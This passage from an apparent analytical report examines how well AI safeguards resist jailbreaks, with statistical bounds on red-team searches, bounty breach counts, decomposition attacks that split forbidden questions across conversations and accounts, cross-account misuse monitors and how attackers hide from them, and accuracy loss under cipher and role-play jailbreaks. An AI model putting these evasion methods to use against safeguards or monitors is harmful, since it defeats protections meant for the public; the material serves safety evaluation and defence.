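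The Journal's five-turn result is consistent with FAR.AI's for the same reason. One dangerous answer from Claude is enough to count as bypassing its safeguards, but a universal jailbreak must get at least 54 answers with one template. The researchers also steered the conversations gradually, a kind of adaptation that FAR.AI had excluded. The two articles don't give the chatbot versions, the number of questions or how Cisco judged the answers, so the result shows that a determined person can get some dangerous information, but not how much.

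Despite these differences, the two studies ranked the developers similarly. In Cisco's test, Grok and Gemini models had the highest conversational rates, and no Claude model's rate was above 16.2%.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the AI safety company's tests on new models, includes a newer automated benchmark that again measures the success of single attacks. It covers 54 models and gives the chance that a model's biological safeguards break within one attempt. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, that chance is 6.2%. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would give about a 72% chance of at least one break. Repeated attempts on the same safeguards aren't independent, so the real figure could be a good deal lower, although iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that chemical and biological safeguards did weaken under sustained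 pressure. The single-attempt rate indicates how soon an attacker can expect a first answer, but not how many other questions the same attack would get the model to answer.

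## What a limited search can prove about completeness

Anthropic's paid testers worked on eight or ten questions, and FAR.AI tried 1,500 of more than 100 million possible attacks. Both results matter mostly for what they suggest about a larger set, such as every question in a subject or every attack that might work. The statistical rules for generalizing from a sample assume that it was chosen at random, and they support weaker conclusions than most readers would draw.

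### From a few questions to a whole subject

Suppose a tester draws ten questions at random from the thousands that the card-trick chatbot refuses, and one jailbreak gets all ten answered. The jailbreak may still fail on many of the others. If it worked on 90% of the questions, it would get all ten answered about a third of the time.

To find the lowest coverage that is still plausible, call the share of questions the jailbreak works on p. The chance of ten answers out of ten is then p¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

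p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the jailbreak works on at least 74% of questions on the subject. With eight questions, the number in Anthropic's later bounties, the bound falls to 69%. Four attacks got all eight questions answered against Anthropic's older filters, but by this reasoning each might have failed on almost a third of questions on the subject.

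We learn much less from a partial success. If six of ten questions get answered, the 95% interval for coverage runs from about 26% to 88%. Sharma and colleagues used this result from their best tester to estimate the chance of getting through a ten-step weapons project at about 1 in 165. If we replace 60% with the ends of the interval, the same formula gives chances from 1 in 650,000 to better than 1 in 4.

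FAR.AI's 72 questions per domain narrow the range. An attack that gets 54 answers just qualifies as universal, but its interval is about 64% to 84%, so its success rate in the wider domain may well be below the 75% bar. Timm and colleagues calculate that a careful attacker would need 103 attempts per candidate to have a 95% chance of rejecting an attack that works exactly 75% of the time and an 80% chance of recognising one that works 85% of the time.

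These intervals account only for random sampling error, and none of the target sets is a random sample. Nobody has a full list of forbidden questions to sample from, so testers choose. Sharma and colleagues picked questions whose answers would be safe to release. FAR.AI avoided requests that sound harmful only because of a stated intention, since an attacker could reword those innocently. It also preferred clear misuse to extreme worst cases, and Timm and colleagues think safeguards may recognise the extreme cases more easily. FAR.AI's first choice probably removed some easy questions and its second some hard ones, so it's unclear whether its set is easier or harder than a random sample would be.

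Related questions also weaken the evidence. If five of the ten card questions concern false shuffles, a single gap in the safeguards could expose the answers to all five, so the tester learns less from ten successes than if the questions were unrelated.

### When a search finds nothing

The same reasoning works in reverse. If an attack succeeds at rate p, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so 1,000 failures can't rule out any rate below that. (A common shortcut is to divide three by the number of attempts. A two-sided interval gives a little under 0.4%.)

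FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in 1,000 random attacks, but it drew them from more than 100 million combinations. The 0.3% bound therefore still allows for 300,000 universal jailbreaks in that pool, though many would be near-copies of each other. The expert's 500 failed attacks are further evidence that the model is well defended, because the same attacks did far better than random ones on weaker models. But the expert chose them by hand, so they don't tighten the bound.

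Timm and colleagues use the bound to estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They multiply four numbers: the price of one attempt, the attempts spent on each candidate attack, the number of candidates an attacker tries before one works, and an allowance for near-duplicates. They normally get the third number by dividing the candidates tested by the successes, with each success weighted by how reliable it looks. With no successes, they would be dividing by zero, so they replace the number of successes with −ln(0.05), or about 3, because a search that would produce three successes on average would still produce none about 5% of the time.

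An attacker would then expect to go through about 330 candidates (1,000 / 3). If each gets the full 103 attempts, the total is about 34,000, and the published lower bound of $14,200 comes to roughly 40 cents per attempt.

Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker must spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This is too strong, because $14,200 is an average. If 0.3% of the attacks in the pool worked, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100 tries, for less than a third of the money. The figure is also the same for every model and domain where the search found nothing. Grok 4.5 on biology gets the same $14,200 as Claude Fable 5 on everything, so readers can't use the figure to rank them.

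The bound applies only to attacks drawn at random from FAR.AI's pool. It does not cover attacks that adapt to the target, which Timm and colleagues left out, or techniques nobody has published. Similarly, no number of failed bounty queries could have ruled out the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found for Anthropic's two-stage filters.

### Estimating what a search has missed

Rager and colleagues' crawl finds many refused topics, but an auditor also wants to know how many it missed. Ecologists face the same question when they trap insects and wonder how many species they haven't caught. Statisticians have also applied it to Shakespeare, treating each distinct word as a species. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted concluded in 1976 that Shakespeare's known works were consistent with his knowing at least 35,000 words that never appear in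 them.

Both kinds of estimate rely on the rarest finds. If many species have turned up only once, others probably haven't turned up at all. If nearly all have turned up several times, few are likely to be missing.

*STADS* (2018), by the computer scientist Marcel Böhme, brought these methods to fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. It uses two formulas. The Good-Turing estimate is the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind:

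chance of something new = (kinds seen exactly once) / (observations)

The Chao1 estimate is the total number of kinds, seen and unseen. With S kinds found in n observations, f₁ of them seen once and f₂ seen twice, it is

total ≈ S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Suppose a crawl of the card-trick chatbot produces 40 lists of ten refused terms each, or 400 observations. The terms fall into 60 topics, of which 20 came up once and 10 came up twice. The chance that the next term belongs to a new topic is about 20 / 400, or 5%. The estimated total is 60 + (399 / 400) × 20² / (2 × 10), or about 80 topics, so the crawl has found about 75% of them. Both estimates can hold because the missing topics are rare and would together make up only about 5% of further terms.

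To apply the formulas to a real model, an auditor would have to record how often each topic recurred. Rager and colleagues' crawler removes the duplicates needed for that count.

*The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies these methods to music research, treats the result as an upper limit on how complete a search is, so at least the estimated remainder is still to be found. But the estimates can also make a search look less complete than it is. In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer had found 4,944 routes through an image-processing program after 12 hours. Chao1 put that at 77.6% of the total, which implies about 6,370 routes. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392, and the estimated total had dropped to 5,408.

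For a crawl, false reassurance is the more worrying error. Böhme notes that the statistics hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Suppose the card-trick crawl starts from false shuffles and moves from each term to similar ones. It might list every kind of sleight of hand several times and never reach tricks that use a hidden assistant. With no topic seen only once, Good-Turing would give a 0% chance of finding a new topic and Chao1 would estimate that none were missing, even if the chatbot refused 40 topics about hidden assistants. Rager and colleagues saw a mild case of this when their best method of prompting for topics missed historical events in China.

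Another weakness of the crawl is that each refused term can become a starting point for further search. One lucky find can open up a whole family of topics, so the chance of reaching a given topic changes as the search goes on. The same is true of fuzzers that reuse successful inputs. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the ordinary estimators substantially understate the remaining risk in such searches. An engineer who used them to decide when to stop might have to search orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

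Finds that arrive in bunches cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth test reaches an unexplored part of a program and raises the number of pieces of code seen only once from 4 to 1,021. Good-Turing then gives 1,021 / 100, or about 10, which can't be a probability. They instead count the tests that contain at least one such piece. There are 3, so the estimated chance that the next test finds something new is about 3%. In their experiments, stopping by Good-Turing wasted seven times as much testing as stopping by their estimate.

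For the crawl, this means counting the lists that contain a topic seen only once, instead of counting the topics themselves. If the 20 topics seen once all came from 4 of the 40 lists, the chance that the next list contains something new is about 4/40, or 10%. Dividing the 20 topics by 40 would overstate the chance as 50%.

How the auditor groups terms can matter more than any of these corrections. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies both formulas to items that language models generate. When the items are grouped finely, nearly every one counts as a new kind and the total looks unlimited. An auditor who counted each phrase about false shuffles as a separate topic would conclude that the crawl had barely started.

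### Whether two breaches are better than 13

Comparing two systems by their breach counts can also be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues recorded 13 serious breaches in 695,000 queries against Anthropic's older filters and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. At the older rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four breaches, so finding two would not be surprising even if the exchange classifier were no better.

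If the two systems were equally hard to breach, each of the 15 breaches would have had a 24.5% chance of being against the exchange classifier, which received 226 of the 921 queries. The chance of two or fewer such breaches would then be about 25%. The table repeats the calculation for the later filters.

| Filters | Breaches | Expected at the older filters' rate | Chance of so few if no better |
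|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 4.2 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 10.6 | 0.11 |
| Final, with probe | 1 | 3.7 | 0.15 |

None of these is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Combining the three newer sets gives 8 breaches in 993,000 queries, and the chance of so few falls to about 0.045. That is modest evidence that the newer filters are harder to breach, but Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between rounds. The calculation also treats queries as independent, although one tester with a good idea may cause several breaches.

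Like the counts, the longer search times suggest an improvement, but they are based on even less data, with four universal attacks on the older filters and one on the exchange classifier. The improvement is plausible because the exchange classifier sees context that the older filters didn't, though the counts alone don't establish it.

### Forecasting answers that come rarely

A run of refusals can't prove that a model will never answer a question, just as a run of failures can't prove that a search is complete. SecureBio sent each BioTIER prompt to a model ten times. By the formula used above for 1,000 failures, ten refusals in a row are consistent with an answer rate of up to 26%.

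Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a few attempts can miss by putting 313 harmful questions to five small open models without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most predictable reply, but 74% at least once when it gave 10,000 randomly varied replies per question. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Commercial models with filters should do much better, but the results show that a model that refuses a question in a few attempts may still answer it once in several thousand.

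Generating ten thousand replies per question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to get by with fewer. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect its replies, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain explanation of a trick, that explanation counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 replies, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so a developer could use it on its own system but an outsider couldn't.

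Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain the altered model instead and estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. So far they have shown this on two small models, for events they could check independently, such as the appearance of particular words.

Both methods give the probability for one exact wording, so even a precise estimate can be badly wrong for the same question worded differently. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question to Microsoft's Phi-4, rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

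*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small sample of queries to forecast the results of a much larger one. The researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances and measured how likely each query was to produce a chosen harmful reply. The highest probabilities in a small sample follow a regular pattern, so they fitted a line to the top ten, on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that later queries resemble the earlier ones, and Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adapt.

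Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, extrapolate in repeated tries at the same questions. They assume that the chance of success per try varies from question to question according to a standard curve, the beta distribution. If n tries have unlocked a share A of the questions, the forecast for N tries is

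1 − (1 − A) × (n / N)^α

where α measures how fast the remaining questions give way. Suppose 100 tries per question unlock 60% of the card-trick questions and α is 0.4. The forecast for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%. In their tests, forecasts from 100 tries to 1,000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for a simple baseline.

The formula failed a later check. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some requests succeeded on nearly every try, others rarely, and many never in 100 tries. No single beta curve fits that pattern. Even with a separate group for requests that never succeed, the formula mispredicted the known results at 100 tries, so the paper draws no conclusions beyond that number. The original formula is also a poor tool for judging completeness. It always climbs towards 100% as N grows, even if the attack will never unlock some questions,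 so it can't help an attacker tell whether such questions exist.

### Coverage needs a list

Red teamers often describe their aim as coverage, but they don't agree on how to measure it. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the goal as a comprehensive view of the harmful things a system might do, and says the field lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores coverage by how many of six threat categories an automated attacker triggers. One success in each category would earn a perfect score, so a perfect score is far from showing that the attacker can extract everything the model refuses to say.

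*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the type of harm named in testers' instructions changed what they elicited about as much as the choice of model did. It calls coverage "largely a design decision, not a discovery". If testers find little in an area, the model may be safe there, or their instructions may not have told them to look there.

Results also depend on how success is judged. *What Counts as Attack Success* (2026) applied eight methods of judging harmfulness to the same replies and found that the choice of judge and cut-off changed the success rates and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. A judge that misses successes loosens every bound above. If it recognises only two in three, roughly FAR.AI's rate in biology, and 1,000 attempts to get a single answer all appear to fail, the true success rate could be as high as 0.45% rather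 than 0.3%.

A limited search can therefore show completeness only for a particular list of questions, judge and method of attack, though within those limits the evidence can be strong. Suppose the card-trick chatbot's developer writes down 2,000 forbidden questions, and an auditor draws 299 at random and tries the attack on each. If the chatbot answers none of them, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the attack works on less than about 1% of the list. Even by testing all 2,000, the auditor would learn nothing about questions the developer left off.

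## Refused answers rebuilt from permitted ones

A list of forbidden questions also leaves out permitted questions whose answers can be combined to work out a forbidden one. Suppose a spectator asks a chatbot how a magician found a chosen card, and it refuses to explain. In a new conversation, the spectator asks whether the pattern on the back of a playing card always looks the same upside down, and the chatbot says that it doesn't. In another, the spectator asks whether people notice when someone turns a deck around while they are looking at their card, and the chatbot says that few do. The spectator can now work out that the back patterns all pointed the same way at first, and that the magician turned the deck around so that the chosen card went back in reversed.

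Neither reply explains a card trick, so the chatbot followed its rule both times. A test that counts refused questions would show 0% coverage, even though the spectator has the withheld content. Researchers call this a decomposition attack because it breaks a forbidden question into permitted ones.

### Measuring what an attacker learns

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) gave the first formal account of the problem. It considers an attacker who wants to know something and benefits from any reply that makes the right answer seem more likely. Most jailbreak research instead assumes an attacker who wants a model to produce a particular forbidden output and either succeeds or fails.

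Take a question whose answer the model should withhold. Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before talking to the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is then

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become. Multiplying by p₁ lowers the score for gains that leave the attacker unsure. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first scores 1.98 and the second 0.02.

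An attacker whose confidence in the correct answer rises from 1% to 50% scores 1.96, while one whose confidence rises from 25% to 90% scores only 1.15. A few questions on which the attacker started out confidently wrong can therefore account for much of the average over many questions.

In the experiment, a small open model attacked a larger, guarded target model. The questions came from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The team kept only biology and chemistry questions that a safety filter flagged as unsafe, and ran the same filter on everything the target read and wrote. They compared decomposition with PAIR, an established jailbreak in which one model keeps rewriting a request to another.

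| Attacking model | Subject | Leakage, decomposition | Leakage, PAIR | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.006 |
| Llama 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |

Decomposition leaked more than PAIR in all four comparisons, though the second difference could easily be chance. It also triggered the filter less often, at most 0.34 times per attack on average, compared with up to 2.07 for PAIR. An attack typically took six exchanges. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR may have done badly partly because it had to get a clear answer to a question that the filter already classed as unsafe. The experiment shows that decomposition works against a filter, but it included only one jailbreak, so it can't show that decomposition beats jailbreaks in general.

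### Why limiting leakage costs usefulness

The theory borrows from privacy research. Removing names from a dataset did not protect the people in it, because a few ordinary details together could identify someone. Researchers responded by limiting how much any release of data could reveal. Glukhov and colleagues apply the same idea to language models, calling a system safe if its expected leakage stays below a limit, ε, whatever questions the attacker picks and whatever the attacker already believes.

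They then construct a system that meets the limit. It gives the model's real reply with probability t and otherwise returns a blank, where

t = ε / (the most that any single question could leak on average)

or 1 if that is smaller. Suppose the most revealing question about card tricks would leak 1.0, and the developer allows 0.1 per exchange. Then t is 0.1, and nine replies in ten are blank. The system treats a printer asking about card backs just as it treats the spectator, so the printer also gets one reply in ten. Glukhov and colleagues prove that usefulness falls to the fraction t wherever a developer applies this method.

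The limit per exchange has to be tighter if the attacker can ask several questions. Over k separate exchanges, the leakage can reach k × ε, plus a further amount if the replies depend on one another. Ten exchanges at 0.1 each could leak 1.0 in total. To hold the total to 0.1, the developer would have to allow only 0.01 per exchange, and 99 replies in 100 would be blank.

Returning blanks at random is a crude defence, and a cleverer one might let honest users learn more. A second theorem therefore covers every system that meets the limit. It caps what an honest user can learn from a reply at ε plus two amounts. The first is larger when the user's question is further from what the attacker wants to know, and the second is larger when the reply makes the attacker more confident in a permitted conclusion. The theorem allows full answers about Roman history, but a user whose question is close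 to a forbidden one can learn little more than the attacker is allowed to.

This proves that a trade-off exists but doesn't show how large it is on a real service. No developer could calculate t, because that would require a complete list of forbidden answers and knowledge of what every attacker believes. But developers do face the trade-off. Claude Fable 5's original biology filter, for example, would also have stopped many of the harmless questions that a dangerous one can be split into, while hindering ordinary biologists.

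### A test that models refuse

WMDP turned out to be a poor test of safeguards. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing, although both had strong safety training. The benchmark can measure what a model knows, but it can't show whether safeguards work, because its questions almost never trigger them. This also weakens the earlier result from Glukhov and colleagues. Their questions had triggered a separate filter, but a leading model would probably have answered most of them when asked plainly.

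Brown and colleagues therefore built a test from questions that weak models get wrong, guarded models refuse, and strong models willing to answer get right. Language models wrote several thousand candidate questions, of which 50 on biology and 15 on cybersecurity passed the checks. No expert confirmed the answers. The team accepted an answer if three strong models agreed on it, so an error that all three shared would count as correct.

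The attacker in the main experiment was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that scored close to random guessing on these questions. Brown and colleagues define uplift as the share of questions the attacker gets right with the guarded model's help, minus the share it gets right alone. Each method could call the guarded model 12 times per question. The table shows the percentage of biology questions answered correctly.

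| Guarded model | Asked plainly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition (improved version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

With only 50 questions, gaps of a few points mean little. The paper counts Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models on which decomposition did best, but one jailbreak did just as well on that model. The result for GPT-5 is clear. It resisted the jailbreaks far better than the other models, but decomposition still got about half of the questions right. Good resistance to jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a model withholds the underlying information. The same caution applies to FAR.AI's zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because its grader scored each reply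 separately against a single forbidden request.

GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions, however, so safeguards that check one request at a time still blocked about half of them.

The gain evidently came from avoiding refusals. On WMDP questions, which the model would answer anyway, splitting the question gave worse results than asking it directly. The gain was also smaller on the cybersecurity questions, partly because models refused fewer of them.

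The gain shrank further when the attacker's own model was better. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the biology questions correctly alone and 78% with GPT-5's help, while Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without it. An attacker with a strong open model may therefore get little extra help from the guarded one.

### Whether the attacker must already know the answer

A sceptic could say that splitting a problem well takes most of the knowledge needed to solve it. The spectator had to suspect that card backs mattered before asking about them. Someone who knows which ten facts make up a dangerous procedure, and how they fit together, may need little help from a chatbot.

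The usual reply is that a weaker unguarded model can split up the question. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), a weak model generated harmless tasks for a leading model, then used the solutions to complete the original task. Together they produced vulnerable code and hacking scripts, among other things, at much higher rates than either model alone. In the 2025 benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B split the questions and assembled the answers, although it couldn't answer the questions alone. Brown and colleagues also trained a version of it to split questions better. This version beat the original when a strong model supplied the answers but not without one, so the training hadn't simply taught it more biology.

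This reply is only partly convincing, because the test was multiple choice. The model that split each question could see the four options, one of which was the accepted answer. A real attacker has no such list, and narrowing the possibilities to four may be much of the difficulty.

Better evidence comes from tasks that aren't multiple choice. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) used difficult cybersecurity puzzles that the open model gpt-oss-120b could not solve alone. When it directed several copies of GPT-5.2, none of which knew the full task, the system solved between 36.7% and 40.0% of them. So a model can evidently direct work that it can't do itself. But these puzzles have definite solutions, and the system could check whether it had found one. A novice assembling a laboratory procedure has no such check, so the sceptic's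 argument is stronger there.

Decomposition is also limited as a way to extract everything a model refuses to say, because it needs a forbidden question to start from. It can recover answers to questions on the attacker's list but can't find questions the list leaves out.

### Monitoring conversations and accounts

A filter that checks one request at a time has trouble detecting a forbidden question split into harmless pieces, because there may be nothing wrong with any single piece. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how often a detector rated a request from a forbidden task as more suspicious than one from a task that models freely answer. Guessing would score 50%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 71% on jailbreak prompts and 60% on pieces of split questions. After training on examples of each attack, it scored 89% and 76%.

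The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tested can catch pieces that appear in the same chat, but even then the alarm may come at the wrong time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents at work. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished harmful transcripts from harmless ones very well, scoring 0.95 out of 1 on split tasks by a measure like the one above. But none of the 17 was good at identifying when the harm occurred in those tasks. Pramod and colleagues gave credit only if the first alarm came after the agent had committed to something harmful and no later than the step that completed the attacker's goal. An earlier alarm disrupts work that may be innocent, and by the time of a later one, data may already have been stolen.

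An attacker who starts a new conversation for each piece escapes a monitor of this kind, so some defences keep a record for each account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues stored each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge them together. With a larger model as the judge, the detection score rose from 71% to 86%. But at a setting that caught 90% of the attackers, 81% to 87% of the alarms were false, which is far too many to block people automatically.

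Attackers can also use several accounts. In a case Anthropic reported in 2025, spies split an operation against thirty targets into small, innocent-looking tasks for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic found them by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that tries to do this automatically and in real time. It groups similar conversations from different accounts and passes a group to a language model once enough suspicion has built up.

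The researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic from programming agents and web chats. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% at a similar error rate. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, both with errors in about 1.5% of harmless conversations.

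That is an improvement, but an error rate of 1.5% means that about 400 of 27,200 conversations were wrongly interrupted. Anthropic's final weapons filters refused a far smaller share of ordinary traffic. The advantage also shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a commercial service would have far more harmless traffic than the simulation did.

Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that attackers could disguise the links between related requests, and the team changed the design in response. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to do, because people who develop a jailbreak tend to reuse variants of it across accounts. Catching these jailbreaks may matter more in practice than the monitor's original purpose, since an automated search for universal jailbreaks sends thousands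 of similar requests. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say that the monitor doesn't solve the problem and that a determined attacker can still hide from it.

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) go further and assume the service knows nothing about who sent a request. Their system looks for requests from any sender that seem to serve the same harmful purpose. It recognised more than 76% of the harmful purposes while flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests, and it cut the success rate of attacks designed to get around it to 18%. However, the harmless requests came from general collections of instructions, so few would have asked for the same pieces of information as the attacks. On a real service, some harmless requests would overlap with attacks in this way, such as when chemistry students ask for facts that a poisoner also needs.

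Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if a service can't link an attacker's accounts, and the attacker can keep trying, no monitor that uses only the requests can reliably stop decomposition attacks without refusing many ordinary users. This adds to the value of identity checks like those OpenAI requires for fuller answers on biology, which make extra accounts harder to get.

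Developers also look for misuse after it has happened. Anthropic describes a system that summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, which helps human reviewers notice harm that shows only in the overall pattern. The company banned the accounts it found misusing its models, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, but banned users keep the answers they already received.

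Some uses of permitted answers would be hard to spot even for someone who could see every request. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that training an open model on a guarded model's harmless answers can give the open model some of the ability that the guarded model's safeguards are meant to restrict.

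## Whether the extracted answers are correct

Suppose a jailbreak gets the card-trick chatbot to explain a false shuffle in ten confident steps, and the fourth step is wrong. A magician would notice the error, but a beginner might practise the shuffle for a week and then give the trick away in front of an audience. Most of the tests described so far would count the answer as a success because they grade its detail, not its accuracy.

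### The jailbreak tax

Checking harmful answers is hard because few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and those who can would also need to know what the model would have written without its safeguards. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using questions with known answers. They made Meta's Llama 3.1 models refuse maths problems and multiple-choice biology questions, then jailbroke the models and checked their answers.

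They named the resulting loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy under the jailbreak) / accuracy without safeguards

Accuracy under the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't raise the tax. If the unguarded chatbot gets 80% of its sums right and the jailbroken one gets 60% right, the tax is 25%, because accuracy fell by a quarter.

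The eight jailbreaks in the study reduced the model's accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%. The largest losses came from attacks in which another model kept rewriting the request. Retraining the model to answer again reduced accuracy very little, so the knowledge had survived the refusal training and the attacks caused the losses. A jailbreak's success rate didn't predict how much accuracy was lost, so ranking jailbreaks by how often they work may give a quite different order from ranking them by how useful their answers are.

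Nikolić and colleagues also tested the safeguards Anthropic built into Claude 3.5 Haiku, by rewording school maths problems so that they seemed to be about bombs or drugs. Two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

Larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy when jailbroken as smaller ones did, which suggests that jailbroken answers will stay unreliable as models improve.

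### Stronger models lose less

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found the opposite in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty testers and expert red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. Nineteen of the 28 put the request into a cipher, and the others used methods such as role-play.

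The team used five multiple-choice science tests, mostly in biology. The table shows the percentage of questions that the weakest and strongest set-ups answered correctly, first without a jailbreak and then averaged over all 28 jailbreaks. Opus 4.6 ran at its highest reasoning setting.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
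| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| VCT (virology, text questions only) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |

On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Most of Opus 4.6's loss came from the cloning test. Without that test, its average loss would be about 3.5%. The cloning questions are long, and a cipher makes them much longer. The typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to each cloning question, compared with one or two thousand on the other tests.

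An attacker cares more about how good the answers are than about how much the jailbreak reduced the model's accuracy. By that standard the result is worse for defenders, because the jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher than an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. Someone who jailbreaks the strongest model can therefore expect better answers than the previous year's mid-range model would give without safeguards.

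Much of the improvement comes from decoding ciphers. A model has to decode a request before it can reason about it, and Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Role-play and similar tricks greatly reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy, but even Sonnet 4, the next model up, lost under 10% with most of them.

The finding about Llama may still be right for those models. The largest of them scored 82.8% on WMDP biology questions before any jailbreak, about the same as Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the 2026 study. The jailbreak tax may only start to shrink above that level. The attacks also differed, since the 2026 study used fixed templates and didn't have a second model rewrite the request.

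### Recall, reasoning and longer tasks

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy less on questions that depend on remembering facts. The average loss across all the models was 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. To measure how much reasoning each test requires, Zhu and colleagues compared a model's accuracy when it answered immediately and when it worked through the question first. Working through the question added 1 point on WMDP and 25 on GPQA Diamond. They call the pattern suggestive because they had only five tests, which also differ in subject and length.

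If the pattern holds, the accuracy of the answers depends on what kind of content an attacker wants. Someone who jailbreaks the card-trick chatbot and asks for the names of ten false shuffles will probably get a good list. They will get a worse answer if they ask it to work out why a particular routine keeps failing.

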